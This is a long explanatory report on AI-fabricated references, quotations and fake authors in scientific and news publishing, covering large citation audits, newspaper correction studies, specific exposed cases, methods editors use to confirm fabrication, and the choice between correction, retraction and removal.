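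One explanation for why invented references get past peer review is that reviewers usually notice them only within their own narrow specialty. Most affected papers contain one or two invented references among about forty genuine ones. Reviewers have several papers to read, often outside their field, and in this community their own submissions may be rejected if their reviews are late.

Reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR also missed invented references. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found 50 of them in papers the reviewers had already read without objecting. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and the conference has since hired it, but anyone can check a count like this by looking up the references.

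### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in The Lancet auditing 2.5 million biomedical papers. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they tried to identify individual invented references. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) reproduces much of the letter.

The team collected the 125.6 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. It kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed number, which normally identifies one specific paper. For each one, a program compared the title in the reference with the title registered under that number. Where they did not match, a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out likely formatting differences, such as a shortened title. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team recorded a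 wrong identifier if the title appeared in any of them, and an invented reference if it appeared in none.

Researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate of invented references rose faster, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

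Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them, and the team used their results to calculate a precision of 91%. About 360 of the 4,046 references the program flagged are therefore probably real works. The team did not estimate recall, the share of all invented references that the program finds.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit by Topaz's team with that of Zhao and colleagues and concludes that both show a widespread problem. The two audits differ greatly on the size of the problem. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in PubMed Central over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in the same library in a single month.

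Most of the gap probably comes from the PubMed ID numbers. PubMed assigns them to real papers, so an invented reference would not normally have one. Topaz's method can detect an invented reference only if it carries a number by mistake, usually one that belongs to another paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that automatic matching by publishers or by PubMed Central adds many of these mistaken numbers. The same reader argued that the most blatant inventions are likely to be among the 23% of references that the team excluded. If so, the Lancet count is a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true scale, although it relies on a statistical baseline, whereas the Lancet team has a list of cases.

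The two audits do agree that the rise was steepest in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues think the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which can write a reference list without being asked for each item.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious. But she said "we are lacking considerable details about the methods", and that confidence in the result should depend on how the team designed and validated its AI system, how it corrected errors, and whether others could reproduce the work. This is a fair objection to the exact totals, since a language model made some of the decisions and 500 entries is a small test. It casts less doubt on the trend, because if the program produced false alarms at a steady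 rate, they would make up a larger share of the few cases in 2023 than of the many in 2026, and the real rise would be steeper than the published one.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives every invented reference the same weight. Hosseini and David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health had argued in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that some citations function as data. In a review of earlier studies, for example, the cited studies are the evidence, so inventing one is close to inventing a measurement. A citation in an introductory paragraph may not support any of the paper's conclusions.

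The audit cannot show how often each occurs, but two of its results suggest that both do. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two invented references, which are often incidental, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references were invented. Review articles, where Hosseini's distinction matters most, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. How serious the references are also matters to the dispute over whether journals should retract such papers. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

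Hosseini also objected that invented references are the easy part of the problem and that nobody can yet reliably find citations that are merely inaccurate or biased. Zhao and colleagues say much the same about their own audit. The cause is also unclear from the letter because, according to Practical Neurology, the researchers could not tell careless use of AI from deliberate fraud or from the output of paper mills, businesses that sell manufactured papers.

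### Are invented references disappearing?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The headline probably refers to a Stanford study that appeared on 2 November. Vladimir Gubailovsky covered that study in the Russian magazine TechInsider on 24 November, under the headline that AI models no longer invent references.

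In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of those experiments, from 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabel Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the works did not exist. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

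Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. In this case that would allow a rate as high as 11%, and the best models do much better. But two related failings, inventing software packages and making things up in niche subjects, have only weakened.

Tests in specialised fields are less encouraging. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, collected 300 references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 28.3% matched no existing publication, and 55% had some verifiable error. The contrast with Stanford's result could be because the questions concerned narrow medical topics, where models have less to draw on, and because none of the three models was among the newest when Queen and Zou ran their tests.

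Studies like this one usually describe models that developers have since replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the comparison appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the comparisons tested a model at least a year old. Published invention rates therefore tend to be too high for current models, though they may be about right for authors who use an older or cheaper one.

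The published literature so far shows no decline in invented references. The Lancet audit found a higher rate in early 2026 than in late 2025. *Testing Our Foundations*, the study of computing education research, confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts are small, and the 17 came from seven publications, but they also rose.

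These findings are consistent with the Stanford result because papers take months to write, review and publish. Papers from early 2026 reflect the models of 2025, and neither of the two large audits covers papers written with the models of autumn 2026. If Queen and Zou are right, the rate of invented references in new papers should begin to fall, and an audit of 2027 publications should show the decline.

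The number of invented references in manuscripts could fall more slowly than models improve, because it also depends on how many references authors take from AI and how many of the invented ones they miss. If authors take 100 references from a model that invents 20 of them, and catch 10, then 10 remain. If a better model invents only 4 in 100, but authors take 300 references from it and, because it seems reliable, catch only 2 of the 12 invented ones, then 10 still remain. These numbers are hypothetical, and a model that almost never invented references would more than offset any plausible growth in use. But a fivefold improvement might not be enough by itself to reduce the number that remain.

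Better models may also attribute claims to real papers that don't support them more often. The Stanford test of references, like the audits, checked whether the cited works existed. Jeong's biomedical agents almost always cited real papers, but some of those papers did not support the claim. If authors move from models that invent references to models that misuse real ones, the rates in all of these audits will fall, but some of the apparent improvement will come from replacing invented references with errors that a title search cannot detect.

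## Who notices a fabrication after publication

An invented quotation or reference that gets past editors and reviewers stays in print until someone notices it, reports it to the publication and gets it to act. The best evidence on how often all three happen comes from newspapers, because since 1936 researchers have asked people named in news stories to mark the mistakes in them.

### What a corrections column measures

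Scott Maier, the Oregon journalism researcher, and Philip Meyer, who wrote *The Vanishing Newspaper*, ran the largest of these audits, which covered 22 US newspapers. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that sources found at least one error in over 59% of local news and feature stories. That share seems to include subjective errors, which are passages a source considers misleading even though the facts are right. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl count only factual errors and put the share for US regional newspapers at nearly half.

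Maier then studied whether sources reported errors and whether newspapers corrected them. According to a 2007 Slate article, researchers clipped 3,600 locally written stories from ten metropolitan dailies and asked a main source with first-hand knowledge of the events in each story to check it for factual errors. The sources who answered found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. Few of them had told the newspaper, and the newspapers corrected very few of the errors they heard about.

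| Stage | Stories | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sent the story to a source | 3,600 | |
| The source answered | about 2,480 | 69% |
| The source found a factual error | 1,220 | 49% |
| The source had told the newspaper | 130 | 11% |
| The newspaper published a correction | 4 | 3% |

The newspapers corrected another 19 of the flawed stories without hearing from the surveyed source, presumably because a reader complained or a reporter spotted the mistake. In total, they corrected 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, slightly under 2%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2%.

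Improving only one of the last two stages, complaints by sources or corrections by newspapers, would not have helped much. If all 1,220 sources had complained and the newspapers had still corrected only 3% of complaints, they would have published about 38 corrections. If no more sources had complained but the newspapers had corrected every error reported to them, they would have corrected 149 stories, or 12% of the flawed ones.

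The table probably overstates how many errors people notice in ordinary life, since the researchers showed each story to someone who knew the facts and asked what was wrong with it. On the other hand, most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, and many sources thought them too trivial to report. Others thought a correction would achieve nothing or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Maier also took the sources' word for what counted as an error, but reporters often disagree, especially where there is room for interpretation.

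The number of corrections a newspaper publishes is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it makes, because it mostly reflects how many complaints the newspaper invites and what it does with them. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years, an increase that more careless reporting probably can't explain. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, which Slate attributed to the newspaper asking for complaints by email and through a free phone line. The Washington Post had let hundreds of correction requests pile up by 2009, some of them five years old. Most US editors and reporters nevertheless told researchers that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

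Maier's figures come from American print newspapers before 2010. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, is somewhat later but also predates chatbots. Its 2008 survey of news sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, against 48% in comparable US data. The Italian figure is weak because only 15% of sources there replied. Misquotation was among the most common complaints, affecting 21% of the US stories and 26.5% of the Swiss ones. This matters more for AI than the totals do, because a newspaper that receives a complaint about an invented quotation has probably received many ordinary complaints about misquotation before, and may treat the new one as another argument over wording.

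The method is also poor at detecting fabrication because it depends on finding the person named in the story. An invented person would have shown up, at most, as an unreturned questionnaire.

Reporting an error is much easier online than it was when Maier did his surveys, and some bloggers were already arguing in 2009 that readers would correct mistakes almost as they happened. Maier replied that someone should test this claim, and the AI cases are a rough test of it.

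### Readers and rival reporters

A reader questioned the invented Poilievre remark the day after The New York Times published it in an article on 14 April 2026. The article also ran on page A7 of the print edition, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The reader, called Iris, replied to a Bluesky post by Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, to ask where the quotation came from. Iris had looked up Poilievre's speeches from March, the month the article gave, and could not find it. The newspaper corrected the article 16 days later.

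For *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026), Cyca asked the newspaper about the delay. A spokesperson answered that the reporter was not a regular user of Bluesky. So Iris had reported the error, but in a place where nobody at the Times was looking. In the editors' note, the newspaper writes that it "learned" of the mistake but does not name the person who pointed it out.

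Iris could check the remark because the article attributed it to a public speech in a particular month. If the Times had attributed it to an interview, a reader would have had nothing to check it against. Poilievre was better placed than anyone to object, but Cyca's account mentions no complaint from him or his party. He had been criticising the defectors, and a politician in that position may not bother to correct a harsher wording.

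The people misquoted in the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, did not complain either. In the summer of 2024 CJ Baker, a reporter at the nearby Powell Tribune who read the Enterprise because it was a competitor, grew suspicious of a new reporter there, Aaron Pelczar. Several of Pelczar's stories ended with a moral, like a chatbot's summary. One, about the comedian Larry the Cable Guy leading a parade, ended by explaining that its structure put the most important information first.

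In *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns*, Baker explains that two quotations in a story about elk poaching set off the investigation. The quotations, attributed to a prosecutor and a game warden, read like a press release, but the authorities had never issued one. Baker asked where the words had come from, and nobody knew. He then checked other stories, and seven people, including Governor Mark Gordon and a liquor store owner, told the Tribune that they had not said what the reporter, Pelczar, quoted them as saying. Pelczar conceded that an AI tool might have made up the quotations, and resigned.

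None of the seven people seems to have complained before Baker got in touch. The governor's staff learned of the two false Gordon quotations only when he called, as Hanson reports in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (2024). Some of the others probably never saw the newspaper, such as Christopher Conselice, an astronomer at the University of Manchester in England, whom Pelczar had quoted as a meteorologist on the weather in Cody. Those who did see their quotations had little to be angry about. "Those are words that I very well could have said," the liquor store owner told Baker, adding that he hadn't said them.

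Maier's figures suggest that this silence is what we should expect. If each of seven people had one chance in ten of contacting the newspaper, the chance that none of them would is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

or about one in two. The real chance was probably higher, because Maier's sources had at least been shown the story.

Unlike most readers, Baker covered the same officials and could call them, knew what a local press release looked like, and could get a good story out of exposing a competitor. Journalists also exposed two of the cases that editors had missed earlier. NRC went through Vandermeersch's newsletter, and a Times reporter asked Rosenbaum for a citation. Staff at The Local, a Toronto magazine, examined a freelancer's published work and found invented quotations from real people. Four publications, including The Guardian and Dwell, took down her stories. An editor elsewhere then wrote to say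 she had assigned the freelancer a story earlier that week.

This kind of scrutiny depends on a competitor or a trade reporter with time to spare, and a town with one newspaper has no competing reporter like Baker.

### Invoices

"Margaux Blanchard" wrote a feature for Wired about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. The people quoted in it do not appear to exist, and Blanchard probably didn't either. In Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Wired's managers recall that the edit raised no alarm and that the writer answered notes promptly and amicably. In the days after publication, Blanchard could not supply the details that the payments system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. A suspicious editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably written by a human. Wired concluded that the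 story was fabricated only after looking more closely at the details and exchanging further emails with the writer.

The Mississippi Free Press had the same experience in April 2026. Kevin Edwards, who edits its opinion section, writes there that a column he published on 7 April seemed ordinary until its author sent an invoice under a different name. He then found that the social media links in the author's emails were dead and that an AI tool had made the headshot. He went back through recent submissions, found a batch of other AI-written columns from fake authors, none of them published, and pulled three columns that were due to run.

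Invoicing exposes this kind of fraud because a bank or payments system requires a real person with a real account. An AI tool can supply a convincing biography for an invented writer, but not so easily a bank account in the same name. In both cases, however, payment came after publication. The check does not apply to unpaid contributors, and opinion pages run a good deal of unpaid work. It also verifies only the writer's identity. Marco Buscaglia, who compiled the "Heat Index" book list, was a real freelancer, and his invoice would have matched his name.

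When one publication discovers a fabrication, others do not automatically find out. Wired took down its Blanchard feature in May 2025, but other outlets still had her work online in late August, when Tobitt first reported the case in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (2025). Business Insider and Cone, an art and culture magazine, removed their articles after Press Gazette asked about them, and SFGate did so after the story was published.

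Several editors had turned Blanchard down. One, at a magazine that runs long reported features, rejected her pitch and made up an example of the kind of source it lacked. Blanchard replied with a new reporting plan that included an interview with the made-up source. Another editor received scholarly articles with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. He said he might have believed her if he had already seen her byline in well-known publications.

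### Citation alerts and searches by program

Academic publishing, unlike newspapers, has citation alerts. Google Scholar emails researchers when a new paper cites them, so someone named in an invented reference may find out about it. In early 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, received an alert about a paper in the International Dental Journal, as Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026). The paper credited him with a Nature article he had never written. The title in the reference resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the DOI did not lead to the preprint.

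In January, Cabanac reported the paper on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published work. In March, the journal corrected the reference to cite his preprint. A co-author, Brett Duane, said that a language model had suggested the faulty citation and that it had been included in the draft by accident.

Few researchers would have noticed as quickly. Cabanac studies fabricated papers, and he had a reason to open the alert because it was odd for a dental journal to cite a computer scientist. A dentist who received the same alert might have been pleased and moved on. Invented references raise a researcher's citation count, so the person cited, who is best able to object, has a small incentive not to. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes real researchers who gained citations from fake papers on SSRN and said they had no idea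 why. One of them, a postgraduate student in Sydney whose work a fake article had cited frequently, told a researcher who contacted him that the article was not his.

Alerts also reach only real people, and many of the authors named in the invented references that Zhao and colleagues studied cannot be traced. Those who can be traced have unusually long publication lists, so they presumably receive many alerts and could more easily overlook one strange entry.

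Outsiders can use software to find invented references in published papers. Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience in Berlin, samples references from Crossref, the main registry of DOIs, and looks for mismatches. He has reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer after checking them by hand. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Taylor & Francis was already investigating some of the flagged publications, and all five publishers promised to look into them.

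The 65 are a minimum, since the software had flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

### Fabrications with nobody to object

Whether anyone objects to a fabrication depends mostly on whom it names. A fabrication is most likely to be noticed when it is an invented quotation from a living person in an article about that person. Scott Shambaugh was the subject of the Ars Technica article, so he was almost certain to read it, and he knew his own blog post. Ars Technica took the article down in under two hours. People are much less likely to notice a fabrication in an article that mentions them only in passing. Conselice was one of several people quoted in a short item about a meteor shower, in a newspaper on another continent, and he would probably never have known.

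More people are in a position to object to an invented book credited to a real novelist, because the author and the publisher both know what she has written, and readers who try to buy the book will fail. Readers of a news quotation have no similar reason to look for its source. A misused reference, which cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't make, is harder to spot. The real author may get an alert, but it will list a genuine paper with the correct title, so the author will see nothing wrong without reading the sentence that cites it.

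Fabrications are hardest to notice when they involve invented people, because those people can't object. Forbes quoted Dr Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist from Cyprus, but neither she nor her patients existed to complain. An invented story often contains several invented people. When Wired's editors asked about the couples in one story, they received polite answers from an author who was also invented.

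An invented person can be exposed through the real organisations they claim a connection to. Edwards found his decisive witness by searching for his columnist's name together with a company on the résumé, where an editor had already realised the same person was fake. A licensing board, university or former employer can also deny knowing someone, but only if a suspicious reader or reporter asks. This check is impossible when the invented person claims no employer or licence. The freelance experts and writers whom Press Gazette investigated in 2026 seem to have been close to this. According to Roush's summary, *Tech publications removing content from fake authors* (2026), four bylines that had appeared in outlets including Forbes and Entrepreneur had thin online profiles and few contact details, and no publication could verify any of them. Hacker Noon and Information Age removed their articles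 after a reporter asked. The same month Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, removed an article by "Daniel Robson" because it could not resolve its doubts about the contributor's identity.

### The cases nobody reported

We cannot tell from these cases how often each route works. Tobitt's tracker *AI journalism mistakes* (2026), the fullest public list, collects the main examples that became news. It includes a fabrication only if someone noticed it and either a publication admitted it or a reporter wrote about it. The sample therefore leans towards well-known outlets, real people with public records, clumsy copy and fake writers who wanted to be paid. A competent fabrication about no real person, in an unpaid column, would be missing however common such fabrications are.

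In some cases, the first discovery prompted a search that found several more fabrications no reader, source or colleague had publicly reported. Baker's questions prompted the Enterprise to review everything Pelczar had written in two months, and by mid-August it had found seven stories containing AI-generated quotations, with more still to read. Edwards found his batch of fake columns only after the invoice. NRC's investigation of Vandermeersch found faults in 15 of 53 posts. It is unknown how many publications would find the same if they looked, since most have had no invoice or phone call to prompt a search.

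## Confirming that a suspect item is fabricated

Reports of fabrication are sometimes wrong. When Naddaf and Quill checked the 100 publications that software had ranked most suspicious, 22 turned out to cite real works, and 13 more were inconclusive. An editor therefore needs to confirm a report before changing the article. The method of confirmation depends on whether the suspect item is a reference, a quotation or a person.

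### References

Naddaf and Quill first followed each reference's link or DOI. If that did not lead to the publication, they searched the web, and then the archive of the journal that had supposedly published it. They called a reference invalid only when every step failed.

A reference with a working identifier may still describe a work that does not exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined the bibliographies of 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabricated references, two of which carried the correct identifier of a real paper. One gave the right arXiv number for the 2023 paper "Self-Refine", but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. An editor has to compare the title, authors, journal and year in the reference with those on the page that the identifier opens. A program may not do this reliably. İlter's automated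 comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine references that mixed real and invented details.

The next step is to open the journal at the cited volume and page. Naddaf and Quill examine an AI-generated reference to an article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378. The three have published together, the first author works on the subject, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI begins like others from that journal but does not resolve. The table of contents is better evidence than a web search because it lists everything published in that volume.

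The last step is to ask the named authors. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes receiving, as a journal editor, a manuscript that credited him with a paper called "Education governance and datafication". He works on those topics and has published in the journal named, but he never wrote the paper. When he searched for the title, he found it credited to him and a co-author in a different journal and year. An author with a very long publication list might forget a minor paper, so a denial is most convincing when the paper is also missing from the journal's contents. It also makes sense to ask whoever cited the work for a copy.

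### Why a search cannot settle the matter

A Google Scholar entry does not prove that a work exists, since some entries come only from other papers' reference lists. Tay notes that Google Scholar labels these as citations and gives them a citation count, but they have no abstract and usually no link to a text. The nonexistent paper that Tay traced had 43 citations and was apparently the one credited to Williamson and his co-author. Some library systems can also turn such a reference into a catalogue record that readers can use to request the paper.

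Zhao and colleagues set a threshold of three mentions for such entries, which is reasonable for estimating a rate across millions of references but would have missed this invented paper. An editor judging a single reference needs to see the work itself or a record from its publisher.

Chatbots can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and linked to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake, depending on the prompt. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model with web search could mark references as real but not as fabricated, and people checked the rest. This protects authors from false accusations, but Tay's experience suggests that a model may also accept invented references as real.

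A failed search does not prove fabrication either. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be found, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit and got 0.14%. The original program had read references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters broke valid identifiers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled as phantoms corresponded to a fabricated reference in the papers' source files.

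A search can also miss a real work because of its language. Zhao and colleagues found unmatched references to articles in non-English journals, some with titles translated into English and others in the original language. An editor who suspects this can search in the original language or write to the journal.

*The mystery of the phantom reference* traces a nonexistent work, which AI did not create, to a sample entry in Elsevier's instructions for authors. By October 2017, 398 works in the Web of Science index had cited the nonexistent work.

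### One reference, step by step

The reference to a supposed *Nature* article that Guillaume Cabanac reported in the *International Dental Journal* shows how these checks work together. The preprint behind the supposed article was *Tortured phrases* (2021), which he wrote with Labbé and Magazinov about garbled wording in scientific papers.

| Step | Result in this case | Other possible results |
|---|---|---|
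| Follow the DOI | It did not lead to the preprint | It opens the work described, so the reference is real; or it opens a different work, so either the DOI is wrong or the reference is invented |
| Search for the title | The closest match was the preprint | An exact match in another journal suggests a copying error; a match only in other papers' reference lists proves nothing |
| Check the journal | Cabanac had never formally published the preprint, so *Nature* could not contain it | Another article fills the pages given, which points to invention; or the archive is unavailable, which leaves the question open |
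| Ask the named author | Cabanac did not recognise the reference | The author supplies the paper |
| Ask the citing author | Brett Duane, a co-author, traced it to a ChatGPT suggestion | The author sends a copy, or cannot explain where the reference came from |

The *Nature* article does not exist, so the reference was invented. Duane called it "a corrupted citation", which is also reasonable because there was a real preprint behind it. İlter would probably have counted it as a metadata error, because that audit did not class references to identifiable works under altered titles as fabricated.

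The journal's correction settles whether the cited work exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions, so an editor would still need to read the preprint to rule out a misused reference.

### Quotations

To check a quotation, the editor should ask the writer for the recording, then the notes, then any document the words came from, and only then approach the speaker. A recording settles the wording. Notes are weaker evidence, and the editor needs to know how the writer made them. Comparing the Ars Technica article with Benj Edwards's notes would not have exposed the false quotations, because they were in both.

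If a quotation is attributed to a document, the editor should search the original, not a summary. Searching for several short phrases helps, because part of a quotation may be genuine, as with Lee McIntyre's in Rosenbaum's book. If the words turn up somewhere else, as Meredith Broussard's did in a radio interview, the quotation is real but the citation is wrong.

Asking the speaker comes last because people misremember and sometimes have reasons to disown what they said. They may also find invented words plausible, as the Wyoming liquor store owner did. It is therefore useful to ask whether they said these words, to whom and when, rather than whether the words sound right.

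If the speaker denies the words and no recording, note or document supports them, the editor cannot prove that the writer or a tool made them up, but the publication has no basis for printing them as a quotation. Denials from several unconnected people, such as the seven in the Wyoming case, are much stronger evidence of fabrication.

### People

To confirm that a person exists, an editor can contact their employer, speak to them live, and look for earlier work that does not depend on press coverage. Waugh's investigation of the supposed art therapist "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" shows what each check can reveal.

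One suspected fake expert's only apparent affiliation was with Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits and listed her as its expert in residence. Her Facebook and LinkedIn profiles all led back to it. A company's own listing is weak evidence that its expert is real. Companies use fake experts mainly to get links from respected news sites and so rank higher in Google searches, according to Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, advises reporters to confirm an affiliation on the institution's own website and to check that the institution is real.

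Nicolaou did not reply when Press Gazette asked her, by email and on social media, to verify her identity. Qwoted suggests a short video call. The freelance journalist Rosie Taylor told Press Gazette that she has phoned every expert since she received three near-identical emailed answers with identical headshots. A call shows that someone is there but not that they are qualified, and Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, has also encountered real people with fake expertise.

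In all of the media appearances Waugh lists, she was only a source of comment, on subjects from the benefits of sunlight to how to retire, so they do not amount to a track record. Press Gazette's headline calls her AI-generated, but the article concludes only that her photograph and much of her output seem to be AI-generated and that the reporters could not verify that she exists. Qwoted removed her after her details proved false. Proving that a person does not exist is harder than proving from a table of contents that an article is missing, but the combined evidence is strong enough for an editor to stop treating her as real.

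It is wise to save copies of the profiles before making contact. After Qwoted flagged "James Allen", a finance expert whom CBS News and the New York Post had featured, his LinkedIn profile disappeared and his company's website went blank.

### AI-text detectors

Qwoted flagged Allen's account because Pangram, an AI-text detector, indicated that he kept submitting AI-generated answers, and because he failed identity checks. Only the failed identity checks are direct evidence about whether he exists.

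AI detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Ricardo Hausmann used AI to condense an accurate column, and scientists may use AI to translate genuine papers. Conversely, two detectors rated Margaux Blanchard's fabricated Wired feature as probably human-written.

Detectors also assign AI scores to human writing. Zhao and colleagues used Pangram to score a sample of arXiv abstracts, including many written before ChatGPT appeared. The average score for these older abstracts varied by subfield, which the researchers attribute to human writing in some fields being closer to a language model's style. They subtracted this baseline before comparing fields. An editor with a single suspect article has no such baseline, so a writer whose field favours formulaic prose may be wrongly suspected. The researchers call text-based detection "inherently imperfect". They also left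 out abstracts shorter than 200 characters, and many quotations are shorter than that.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would be a poor test for fabrication, because AI-written text can be accurate. Suppose AI wrote 200 of a magazine's 1,000 articles and 20 of those contain fabricated content. A perfect detector would flag all 200, including the 180 with no fabrications. A detector that also wrongly flagged 2% of the 800 human-written articles would add another 16. These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem remains as long as people use AI for ordinary writing. A high score can be a reason to check an article's quotations and references first, but someone still has to check them to confirm fabrication.

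### Checking the author's other work

Once an editor has confirmed one fabrication, the rest of the piece is worth checking, because a few papers contain many more. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were in just two papers, which also had unusually many other faults in their reference lists. A full check will often find little more, since most of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two invented references.

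Investigators can search for the fabrication itself, as Williamson did with the title of the nonexistent paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch searched reference lists for the placeholder authors "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" together and found more than 300 suspicious articles. An editor can search the archive for an invented person's name and any brand linked to it. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in the British press.

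The editor can check the author's earlier work by reading everything or by starting with a random sample. Ten posts chosen at random from Peter Vandermeersch's 53 would have included at least one of the 15 faulty ones about 98% of the time. If only two of the 53 had been faulty, the same sample would have missed both about two times in three. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against frequent fabrication but weak evidence against an occasional lapse. If the editor finds another fabrication in the sample, they should read everything since the author began using the tool. Relying on the author to identify the affected pieces is risky, as Vandermeersch's silence showed.

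Checking every suspect item can take a lot of work. For *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references, about 160 each, and confirmed 739 as invalid. A newspaper checking one writer's quotations would have far fewer items.

Some items will remain undecided. İlter left four references unresolved and calculated that the fabrication rate would rise from 0.14% to 0.19% if all four were invented. An editor can record an item as unresolved, list the checks made, and give the author a deadline to produce the work, the notes or the person. If the author produces nothing new by then, more searching is unlikely to help.

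## Choosing between a correction, a retraction and removal

After confirming that a quotation, reference or person is invented, an editor decides how much of the piece can stand without it. The New York Times article on Canadian politics is still accurate without the remark wrongly attributed to Pierre Poilievre, but removing the invented couples from Margaux Blanchard's Wired feature would leave no article.

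### What speaks for each remedy

A correction suits cases like the Poilievre article. It keeps the accurate part available and puts the right version where readers will look for it, but it only works if a right version exists. The Times had a real speech to quote, and the International Dental Journal could cite Guillaume Cabanac's preprint in place of a nonexistent Nature article attributed to him. When no real source supports a claim, the editor has to cut or rewrite it.

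Retraction is for articles that readers can no longer rely on. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) gives its purpose as correcting the literature, "not to punish the authors". This helps in AI cases, because an editor can usually establish that a reference is invented but seldom what the author was thinking. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) fitted these cases less well. Its first ground for retraction was clear evidence that the findings were unreliable, and an invented reference in an introduction may not affect the findings. The 2025 edition gives editors a more direct route because it includes undisclosed AI use as a ground.

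If the editor does not yet know enough to decide, an expression of concern can warn readers in the meantime. Inman, writing for the Council of Science Editors, considers one suitable when, for example, an investigation is still running or the authors have not yet supplied information the journal requested.

Removal is the quickest way to stop a false quotation from doing further harm to the person it names. But people who have already read the piece get no explanation, and editors elsewhere can't learn which byline to look for in their own archives. A publication can avoid most of these problems by also posting a notice, as Ars Technica did after taking its article down in under two hours. Medical journals follow a stricter rule. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks them to keep retracted articles public and label them clearly.

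News organisations each write their own rules and have no shared code as detailed as COPE's. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019), a research review from a project at Arizona State University, found little research on how newsrooms correct online stories. It reports that journalists often sort errors into low-impact ones, such as typos and wrong dates, and high-impact ones, such as factual errors, and that the category can decide how they handle a mistake. An invented quotation can easily be misclassified as low-impact because the words are often bland, but it still tells readers that a real person said something they did not say.

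### Should a journal retract every paper with an invented reference?

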